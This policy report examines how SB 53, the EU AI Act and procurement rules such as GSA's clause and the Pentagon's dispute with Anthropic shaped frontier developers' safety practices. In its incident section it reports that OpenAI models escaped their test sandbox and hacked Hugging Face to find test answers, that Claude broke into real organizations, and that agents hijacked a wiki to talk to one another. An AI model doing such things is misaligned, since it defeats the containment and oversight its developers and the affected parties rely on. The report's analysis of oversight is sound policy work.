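Before either law applied, the leading developers published safety frameworks and reports on new models, and some let outsiders check their reasoning. In October 2025 Anthropic released a report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work or act against the company's wishes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, saw an unredacted draft and published its own assessment, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic described the exercise as practice for possible future obligations under its own safety policy and did not mention the law as a reason.

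Outside assessment continued on a voluntary basis in 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the AI agents they use internally, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

| Practice | Before the rules | Under the rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | Leading developers published one by choice | Large developers must publish one and follow it (California) |
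| Report on each new model | Common but uneven | Compulsory for large developers (California) |
| Outside testing | By choice | Still by choice in California, but the company must disclose how far outsiders took part |
| Serious incidents | Disclosure at the company's discretion | Reports to California's Office of Emergency Services and the EU's AI Office |
| Risks from internal use | Occasional voluntary reports | Regular confidential summaries (California) |
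| Whistleblowing | Company policy and general law | Anonymous channel and extra protection for safety staff (California) |
| Notice that a company is developing one of the most advanced models | At the company's discretion | Compulsory (EU) |

Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. But California's statute exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from the state's public records law, so journalists can't obtain them through records requests. Compliance with these reporting duties, which added the most to what companies already did voluntarily, is therefore the hardest for outsiders to verify.

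Some companies weakened their voluntary promises over the same period. In its latest index of AI companies' safety practices, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models crossed certain danger thresholds, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 allows such changes if the company explains them publicly.

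### Who signed the Code of Practice

Kroet reported on August 1, 2025, that 26 companies had signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026. Some of the early signatories were no longer on the list, but those four remained.

| Position | Companies |
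| --- | --- |
| Signed all three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 14 others |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Not on the list | Meta, which refused to sign; DeepSeek |

xAI has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. From the point of view of a safety organization, it accepted the chapter that matters most.

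The number of signatories overstates how widely the Code's safety chapter is used. The chapter covers only the few providers whose models pose systemic risk, so it probably doesn't apply to most of the 14 other signatories. Meta is the most important American developer that didn't sign. It still has to comply with the Act, and it joined METR's pilot study along with three companies that did sign, so not signing doesn't prove that a company behaves differently.

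### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

For the first year, the AI Office could not compel companies to act. It held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them, which it still regards as its "first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. On August 2, 2026, it gained the power to demand information and access to models, order companies to reduce risks, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, that would be $300 million, 300 times SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

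The office is small for the job. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked some of the most advanced developers how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules.

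*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests. The two companies had already volunteered documents about the break-ins, but the AI Office found them insufficient. If the report is right, this is the best evidence so far that the law adds to voluntary disclosure, since the office could now insist on more. The companies' answers are not public, so it is not known whether they changed their practices as a result.

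### California's first year

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) set up a secure portal for the reports that SB 53 requires, as described in its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. At a hearing on August 10, 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. She later asked Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the office, whether any reports had arrived. He gave no number but said that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their recent incidents and that OpenAI's had not met the law's threshold, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

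This exchange doesn't show that companies broke the law. A company on the standard schedule would have sent two summaries of internal-use risks by then, and Snow may not have wanted to discuss confidential documents. The state's first anonymized summary of incident reports, due in January 2027, should settle part of the question.

Snow also said that the office had briefed the developers on their reporting duties after the summer's incidents and was still writing its procedures for responding to reports. By then the law had been in force for seven months. Revanur of Encode valued state laws like SB 53 mainly for the offices and expertise they create. This evidence suggests that California was slow to build them.

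Only California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can seek penalties under SB 53. He was setting up an AI accountability program in February, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). But the case he discussed then was about sexualized images made by xAI's chatbot, which has little to do with catastrophic risk.

In September Bonta opened an investigation into OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In describing his oversight of the industry, he mentioned consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights laws, but not SB 53, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter item based on Politico's reporting. He also had a 2025 agreement with OpenAI, in which he approved its corporate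 restructuring in return for security commitments. Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation too, so a state evidently doesn't need SB 53 to question a developer.

### The Midas Project's complaint

SB 53 makes a company's own safety framework legally binding. Within six weeks of the law taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its safety commitments, and therefore the law, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". No ruling or penalty has come to light, so the allegation remains unproven.

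The complaint shows how the law can help a small organization. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's public framework with a public release and argue that the difference was illegal. A year earlier, it could only have accused OpenAI of hypocrisy. But The Midas Project can't sue the company under the law. The law also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because vague promises are harder to break.

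### Did the companies report the 2026 incidents?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two of its models, the already released GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, with their usual safety restrictions reduced. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that separated them from the internet and used it to get online. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to look for them. Between July 9 and 13 they took about 17,600 hacking actions, according to the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Hugging Face stopped the attack and announced it on July 16. OpenAI acknowledged its role several days later.

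Anthropic then searched about 141,000 logs of its own tests. One of its representatives told the August hearing that the company had found three cases in which Claude, its AI model, had broken into the systems of real organizations. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but an outside company running the test had left the connection open. Meta disclosed a similar incident.

#### California

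Snow described all of these disclosures as voluntary. SB 53 mostly requires reports of incidents that have caused death, injury or catastrophic harm. A model deceiving its developer can also count if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe, but not if it happens during an evaluation. The Hugging Face break-in physically hurt nobody and began in an evaluation. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

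Wiener told the same site that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would have covered the incident. He had an interest in saying so, since he wrote the bill and was running for Congress. Encode's Nathan Calvin said more specifically that SB 1047 would have led to compulsory audits. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident, but only on terms that OpenAI agreed to. They could examine 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities as early as May, and they agreed not to assess its safeguards or its response. An auditor with legal authority might have been able to ask about the earlier activity, the safeguards and the response. SB 53's sponsors had lost a requirement for compulsory audits in the final negotiations.

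#### The European Union

OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, according to an earlier report that Euractiv links to. Commentators disagree about whether it had to. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the break-in probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a product goes on the market. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, replies that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe, so its provider had to report serious incidents. Both arguments have some merit, since one of the models was on the market and the other was not. The AI Office's request to OpenAI suggests that the office does not think the exemption settles the question.

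In a second incident, OpenAI agents took over a disused German wiki in the spring and posted about 18,000 messages there over two months, partly to communicate with one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on September 5. The Commission later said OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when it did so, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Code of Practice gives companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Nobody has shown that the incident caused measurable harm, so it is unclear whether either deadline applied.

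| Incident | California | EU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | Below the reporting threshold, according to the state | OpenAI notified the EU; its duty to do so is disputed |
| Anthropic models at three organizations | Voluntary disclosure | Formal request for information; no incident report has come to light |
| OpenAI agents on the German wiki | Not covered, according to Mission Local | OpenAI filed a report on an undisclosed date |

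### What an outsider can learn from Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026 is unflattering in places. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi discusses the report's sections on an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and on a training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behavior (behavior its developer did not want).

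Anyone can read the company's argument, look for weak steps and quote it back to the company later. This is easiest for misaligned behavior, where the report sets out the reasoning more formally than for automated research or chemical and biological weapons.

Readers of the public version of a report can't tell whether the evidence left out would change the conclusion. METR could better judge two reports that Anthropic issued in February 2026 because it also saw unpublished material.

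Such access can improve a report as well as test it. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's February report on sabotage risk, received a revised version on March 3 and expected the public text to change accordingly. In May it examined the other report's claim that Anthropic's models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported this conclusion, which doesn't mean that the risk was high.

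Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act required Anthropic to publish its risk reports at such length or to show METR the unpublished material. SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments, and the AI Act does not make companies publish theirs in full. Anthropic produced its first report of this kind under its own safety policy, before SB 53 took effect.

The law may still affect such reports indirectly. If a company promises them in its SB 53 framework, it has to produce them until it changes the framework. An overly reassuring report could also violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements about risk. A cautious lawyer might therefore insist on accuracy or advise the company to publish less.

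### Why the laws' effect is hard to isolate

Comparing the companies' conduct before and after the rules can't show how much of the change the rules caused. SB 53 and the AI Act cover nearly all the leading Western developers, so there is no similar group of uncovered companies for comparison. Meta, which refused to sign the Code, offers only a weak comparison because the Act applies to it anyway.

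Companies may also change before a law takes effect. Anthropic published its first risk report a month after Newsom signed SB 53, when the EU's duties already applied. Anthropic said it was following its own policy, and that may be the whole explanation. But a company that expects a legal duty has good reason to practice early, and in a simple before-and-after comparison that practice would count as voluntary.

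The 2026 break-ins make the comparison even harder. OpenAI said in August that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). That is a larger change than any SB 53 is known to have caused. It came after a public embarrassment, while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to investors, and within weeks of the AI Office gaining its powers. Any of these could have contributed.

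The same month, OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53, although it had lobbied against the law in 2025. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the company might want to help prevent a catastrophe, but that stricter rules could also hinder its competitors. The request could also reassure regulators and investors after the hack. Any of these motives could explain the request, so it is little evidence of which one mattered.

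The incidents suggest that a legal duty to report would add most when nobody outside the company knows what happened. OpenAI could not have kept the Hugging Face break-in quiet for long, because the victim had already announced it. OpenAI's leaders knew about the German wiki for weeks but confirmed it publicly only after outsiders had found it. Anthropic searched its old logs and disclosed what it found, which shows that companies sometimes volunteer bad news, but it did so when the whole industry was under scrutiny. SB 53 leaves out many incidents that only the company knows about, because it usually requires someone to have been hurt.

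The clearest evidence on enforcement comes from copyright. Euractiv reported that during the year when the AI Office could not enforce the AI Act, many developers published only sketchy summaries of their training data or none at all. The formal requests of August 2026 went to companies that had not published the required form or had ignored informal questions. If the missing summaries now appear, it will be reasonable to credit enforcement, because the legal duty alone had not produced them.

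## Contract records: what governments demand when they buy AI

Governments buy AI as well as regulate it, and they can set conditions on what they buy. In 2026 the US General Services Administration (GSA), which handles most federal technology purchasing, wrote a contract clause that lets officials test language models for safety and requires sellers to report weakened safeguards. In the same year the Defense Department excluded Anthropic from its contracts after the company refused to lift two limits on how the military could use its models. Small AI safety organizations had little part in either decision.

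### How a purchase condition changes a product

An agency can set purchase conditions without a new statute, as long as a company wants the sale, and it can put the same wording into many contracts at once. GSA intended its AI clause for government-wide contracts such as the Federal Supply Schedule, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Other agencies order from these contracts instead of negotiating their own.

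The condition can also reach a company that sells to the government only indirectly. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, explain that GSA's June draft passed duties down the whole supply chain, including to developers with no government contract. A developer whose model ran inside another firm's chatbot might therefore have had to comply.

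A safety condition in a government contract benefits other customers only if the company sells them the same product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer makes $40 million a year in profit from federal sales. Meeting a new safety condition in every copy of its model would cost $10 million a year, and maintaining a separate government version would cost $15 million, so the company would change the model for everyone. If some private customers disliked the change and this raised the cost of changing every copy to $20 million, the company would build the government version instead, and the public would gain nothing. If both options cost more than $40 million, the company would stop selling to the government.

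The reasoning is the same as for the Brussels effect, but a company usually loses less by giving up one customer than by leaving a whole market. Some groups worried about unwanted spread, and a letter described by the National Fair Housing Alliance urged GSA to assess whether government configurations of AI might spill over into private use.

### What federal contracts are worth

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Even if Anthropic had received all of it in one year, it would have equaled 40 percent of SB 53's revenue threshold, which the company exceeds many times over. This suggests that a leading developer could survive the loss of any single government customer. However, one contract with one department is weak evidence of total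 federal spending on AI, which also includes civilian agencies and AI built into other software.

Losing the government's approval can cost a company much more than losing its orders. Anthropic says the Pentagon's action against it has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic is suing, so it has reason to give a high estimate. But losses far larger than the government's own orders are plausible, because defense contractors buy AI too, and many of them would avoid a supplier that the Pentagon had declared a danger.

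### GSA's clause of autumn 2026

GSA issued the clause in late September as a "class deviation", a departure from its purchasing regulation for a group of contracts. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that contracting officers could use it immediately. It became mandatory on October 19. GSA plans a formal rulemaking later but can rescind the clause on its own until then.

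GSA published a draft on March 6, allowed two weeks for comments and expected to add the clause to its main contracts in late March or April, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). Objections stretched the process to more than seven months. That was not much quicker than SB 53, a contested law that took less than nine months from its introduction to Newsom's signature.

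The clause applies when the government buys a language model, a chatbot, an AI agent or a similar product in which a language model is an important feature and handles government data. It does not cover AI that a contractor uses only inside its own business, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It does cover subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or run the model if they handle government data. The clause overrides a seller's policies or terms of service where they conflict.

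#### The right to test

The government may run automated assessments of a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content", and any other factor it chooses. GSA's first proposal, the March draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), let officials run their own tests at any time on the version of the product that government staff used. The seller had to supply the tools for running them, and GSA could keep the questions secret, which would stop a company from training its model to pass.

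The clause is stronger than SB 53 in one respect, because SB 53's negotiators removed compulsory outside audits. But agencies may never use the right it gives them, and it applies to products already on sale, so nobody can use it to delay the release of a dangerous model. The clause also lets officials decide what counts as safety, so they could measure how often a model helps someone make a biological weapon, or only how often it leaks personal data.

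#### The seven-day notice

A seller must tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails or behavioral constraints, increases its bias, or makes it less truthful or less capable. Under the March draft, the notice had to describe the change, its purpose and how the seller had evaluated it.

This part of the clause comes closest to what safety organizations usually ask for. An agency would learn about weaker safeguards that the company might never have announced. However, the company can make the change before reporting it, and it decides for itself whether the change is large enough to report. The notice also goes only to the government, whereas companies must publish changes to their SB 53 frameworks.

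#### The right to suspend use

The government can suspend its use of a model "at any time". In the June draft, a suspension would have lasted until the seller had dealt with performance problems. The final wording is broader, and an official could suspend use of a model for being too dangerous or for refusing too many requests.

GSA also requires sellers to report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. If the government ends an order because of a violation, the seller's liability for the cost of removing the model can't exceed 25 percent of the order's value. Agencies have had to use the clause for less than two months, so there is little evidence yet of how they will enforce it.

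### How the drafts changed

The March draft would have done more to remove safeguards than to add them. It would have required sellers to license their AI systems to the government "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the systems from refusing tasks because of the seller's "discretionary policies". A company's ban on using its model for surveillance, for example, would not have applied to the government wherever surveillance was legal.

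GSA added that it was not asking companies to retrain their models. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2026) and three other civil liberties groups thought this made the draft contradictory, since many refusals come from a model's training. Sellers can't remove a trained refusal as easily as they can delete a sentence from their terms of use. The groups expected companies would have to make their systems answer regardless of the risk.

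Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026) gives examples of uses of AI that might be legal but harmful. An agency could build psychological profiles of people who apply for disability benefits to find those least likely to appeal a refusal. It could also monitor its employees' social media for signs of disloyalty. The group argues that human bureaucracies work slowly enough for courts and Congress to stop a legally doubtful policy, while an agency with AI could carry it out before anyone intervened.

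The March draft also required a seller to disclose whether it had modified its AI system to comply with any regulatory framework from outside the US federal government. Such frameworks would presumably have included the EU AI Act and SB 53. GSA did not say it would penalize sellers for these changes, but an agency hostile to those laws could have used the answers to choose a different supplier.

In June GSA published a much narrower draft. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the new draft would let the government use a model only for the purposes set out in each contract. GSA made further changes after a listening session in July and more than 75 written comments.

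| Subject | March draft | Later change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contracts covered | All contracts for AI capabilities | Purchases in which a language model handles government data |
| Permitted uses | Any lawful government purpose | Limited to the contract's purposes (June) |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Preference for US-controlled models (June); some exceptions for open-source AI (final) |
| Political neutrality | Follow "unbiased AI principles" | Mostly replaced by "reasonable efforts" to be accurate and objective (final) |
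| Government testing | Allowed | Kept |
| Notice of weaker guardrails | Within seven days | Kept |
| Suspension | Until problems are resolved | At any time (final) |

The testing right and the seven-day notice were already in the March draft, so they didn't come from the comments on it. GSA probably had mixed motives. A 2025 executive order had told agencies to buy only language models that followed "unbiased AI principles", and the draft gave the government a way to check whether models complied.

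### Whose requests GSA met

Industry and civil society groups both opposed the license for any lawful purpose. MacKenzie's *ARI warns GSA* lists BSA alongside Americans for Responsible Innovation and the civil liberties groups. BSA, the software association that had opposed rules for general-purpose AI in Brussels, has OpenAI and Microsoft among its members. GSA dropped the license in June, and EPIC (2026), a privacy group, counted this among the draft's main improvements. EPIC and its partners then concentrated on the "unbiased AI principles", which BSA also considered infeasible.

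Companies focused on who would be responsible for models they hadn't built. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Nvidia warned the June draft would exclude open models from federal contracts, because their publishers never see government data and could not meet the draft's requirements. Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its platform, asked GSA to withdraw the rule and disputed the agency's authority to issue it. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued that contractors could be responsible only for what they controlled. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, wanted a phased start and relief for developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

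Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, had the most precise success. At the July session, she proposed a test for deciding which records of the government's AI use deserved protection. Will (2026) points out in *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that the final clause defines "government usage context" in nearly the same terms.

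| Request | Who made it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drop the license for any lawful purpose | Americans for Responsible Innovation, Center for Democracy & Technology and partners, BSA | Met |
| Remove or rework the "unbiased AI principles" | Center for Democracy & Technology and partners, BSA | Mostly met |
| Attach duties to firms that handle government data | Nvidia | Met |
| Protect records that reveal how the government works | Tillipman | Met |
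| Relieve open-weight developers of unworkable duties | PSC | Partly met |
| Hold contractors responsible only for what they control | Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, Palantir | Partly met |
| Withdraw the rule | Palantir | Refused |

Of these seven requests, GSA met three in full, met three partly or mostly, and refused one. Nonprofits took part in two requests, of which GSA met one in full and one in part. Trade groups took part in four, of which GSA met one in full and three in part. Of the three requests from individual companies, GSA met one in full, met one in part, and refused one. The one request from an academic succeeded. These are only some of the more prominent requests in dozens of comments, so the proportions mean little.

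The nonprofits had industry support for both their requests, so GSA never had to choose between them and the companies. Their success is therefore weak evidence of what they could have achieved alone. This is a bootleggers-and-Baptists coalition against a rule, in which BSA wanted to protect its members' business and the civil liberties groups wanted to protect people from surveillance.

Safety organizations had little visible part in this. Among the prominent commenters, Americans for Responsible Innovation is the closest to a safety organization, but it works on emerging technologies in general, and its letter was about surveillance and government abuse. The other nonprofits mostly work on privacy and civil rights.

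This may have been a missed opportunity. Tillipman's suggestion had a high multiplier because one specialist's idea now shapes a definition in many federal AI contracts. A small safety organization could similarly have suggested which dangerous abilities an agency should test for, or asked that government AI safety experts receive notices of weaker guardrails. GSA plans another comment period during its formal rulemaking, so these suggestions could still be useful.

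### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In fall 2025 the Defense Department approached Anthropic about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, an internal military platform. The department objected to Anthropic's terms, which ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and asked for wording that allowed "all lawful uses", according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026). Anthropic refused, arguing that AI was not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

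The government's response went well beyond canceling a contract. On February 27 and March 3, 2026, President Donald Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products endanger national security. They also told every federal agency to stop using its products and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business. The opening of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) summarizes these actions. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). GSA published its March draft, with the license for any lawful purpose, later the same week.

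The Pentagon could have wound down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary purchasing procedures, according to the law blog Notice & Comment, but it used two laws about supply chain risks instead. Legal challenges under one of them go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, Lawfare explains.

#### Judge Lin's ruling

Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the first designation and both wider bans on March 26. The Justice Department had already retreated from Hegseth's broad order in court. It said military contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers, and even as a general tool for writing software for the military, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

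Not all of Anthropic's supporters favored AI regulation. Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression et al.'s *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) brought together free-speech groups, the libertarian Cato Institute and the Chamber of Progress, an industry group that had opposed SB 53. These groups could object to the state punishing a company for adopting safety measures even if they disagreed about whether the state should require them.

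At a hearing in July, government lawyers defended the exclusion of a supplier that had insisted on precautions. They argued that AI models were too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate like a piece of hardware. Safety researchers often make a similar point to argue for more testing and stronger precautions.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticizing the government and had no real basis for thinking it would sabotage its own model. She concluded that they had violated the company's right to free speech and had denied it proper notice and a chance to respond. Her ruling also covered final orders at eight other agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk. But she rejected the company's separation-of-powers claim and some claims against agencies that had taken no action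 or only temporary measures, Law & Crime reports.

#### The appeals court's ruling

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, had earlier refused to suspend the second designation while it heard the case. It weighed the limited financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld that designation two to one.

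Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority reasoned that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked, and that the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation already under way. Katsas took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly restricted model could shut down in the middle of an important operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

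The majority also rejected the free speech argument. In its view, the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported stricter AI regulation.

| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Wider bans | Blocked | Not before the court |
| Government's motive | Punishing criticism | Refusal of a contract term |
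| Notice and chance to respond | Inadequate | Adequate |
| Designation | Unlawful | Lawful |

#### How the rulings fit together

The judges read the government's motives very differently, but they ruled on different designations, so both decisions could stand. After September, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors did for it. But Lin had blocked the orders that would have stopped those contractors from using Claude elsewhere and kept civilian agencies from buying it. Either outcome could change on appeal. Anthropic said it was considering further review, and the Associated Press expected the government to fight Lin's ruling.

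Neither ruling gives a company the right to a government contract. In her March order, Lin (2026) said that the Pentagon did not have to use Anthropic's products and could lawfully move to another provider. So even if Anthropic won every appeal, an agency could prefer a supplier that accepts fewer limits on how officials use its models.

### Buying power without a fixed purpose

Working through contracts is risky for a small safety organization because officials can reverse their demands. In March 2026 GSA wanted to override companies' usage limits, but by October it required notice of weaker guardrails. Each draft needed only the agency's decision, so a contract clause is easier to reverse than a statute.

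Anthropic kept its limits despite the Pentagon's pressure, although it says it lost an enormous amount by doing so. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes companies will keep unpopular safeguards. But Anthropic has built much of its reputation on safety, and other developers may give in more easily. The Pentagon also did not need Anthropic to agree, because it could turn to OpenAI the same day.

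A contract that allows "all lawful uses" leaves the law as the main limit on what officials may do. If Congress banned a use of AI, that contract would no longer permit it, whichever company supplied the model. A nonprofit worried about autonomous weapons or surveillance might therefore achieve more by campaigning for a ban than by persuading one developer to refuse those uses. However, Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that each administration interprets the law for itself, and courts may take years to correct a wrong interpretation.

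GSA's final clause poses a milder version of the same risk. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but told Will that "unsolicited ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final version left less room for political misuse, though an official could still pressure a seller. An agency can use the clause to test models for dangerous behavior, but it can also test for refusals and suspend a model that refuses too often.

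## Contract records: governments as customers of small safety evaluators

A government with the right to test AI models still needs good tests, and few officials can write them. Only 40 of the 140 people at the EU's AI Office were working on AI safety before its enforcement powers began, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Governments therefore buy tests from outside suppliers, including small AI safety organizations. Such an organization could affect every company the government oversees by helping to decide what to test and which results should worry officials. But a contractor can only advise, and no contractor's finding is publicly known to have delayed or restricted a model.

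### The AI Office's €9 million tender

In 2025 the AI Office invited bids for €9.08 million of work to help it enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The money came from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, and bids were due by August 25, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*.

The contractors help the office use three articles of the Act, according to the European Commission's tender notice *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Article 89 lets the office monitor whether companies comply, and Article 92 lets it evaluate their models. Article 93 matters most for a model's release because it lets the Commission request that a company reduce a risk or restrict the model's availability.

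The tender had six parts, called lots, and organizations could bid for each one separately. The budgets in the table come from *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a forum post by an adviser on EU procurement.

| Lot | Budget | Leader | Others in the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI | SecureBio, SaferAI; subcontractors GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp |
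| Cyberattacks | €2 million | Capgemini | Wavestone, LNE (a French public testing laboratory) |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million | Unknown | Unknown |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | Unknown | FAR.AI, as a subcontractor |
| Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million | Technopolis | TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark, academics from Leiden and Oxford |
| Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million | Unknown | Unknown |

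It would be especially useful to know who won the loss-of-control lot, because loss of control is where safety organizations have the clearest advantage over ordinary consultants.

The adviser wrote the post to persuade safety organizations to bid. The adviser complained that AI contracts usually went to "the same standard consultants" because they knew the paperwork, whether or not they knew the subject. An organization with fewer than 15 people would need a partner, the adviser said.

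Of the three known leaders, FAR.AI is a safety nonprofit founded in 2022, and the other two are consulting firms. One of them, Capgemini, has more than 410,000 employees and had revenue of €22.5 billion in 2025 (Capgemini, 2026). The entire budget of its lot is less than the company's average hourly revenue that year.

The nonprofits have more use for the money, though the amounts are small. If FAR.AI's group receives its full budget over three years, its six organizations will share €600,000 a year, an average of €100,000 each. SaferAI once sought $300,000 to fund its next stage of work, so an average share would make a significant difference to it.

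The AI Office would presumably have hired someone else if FAR.AI had not bid, so FAR.AI's influence is the difference between its tests and the tests a rival would have run. That difference could be large if the adviser is right about consultants, but the adviser's company earns its money by helping organizations bid, although it offered to help this community for free.

### What a contractor delivers

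The five lots on specific risks call for similar work. The contractor holds workshops with the AI Office and produces a risk model, which explains how AI could contribute to a particular kind of harm and includes scenarios and thresholds. A hypothetical biological threshold is that students can complete a dangerous laboratory task with an AI model's help but not without it.

The contractor then fits existing public tests into the risk model and writes new ones that only the Commission may use. It also writes a standard procedure for assessing the risk and briefs officials on new models and incidents. On request, it runs more complicated studies. These include red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful, and uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's performance on a dangerous task.

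SecureBio (2026) plans to adapt tests it already has, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, and write new ones for threats that existing tests miss. It will also compare models' scores with those of human experts. Officials need that comparison to tell whether a score of 40 percent, for example, is above or below expert level.

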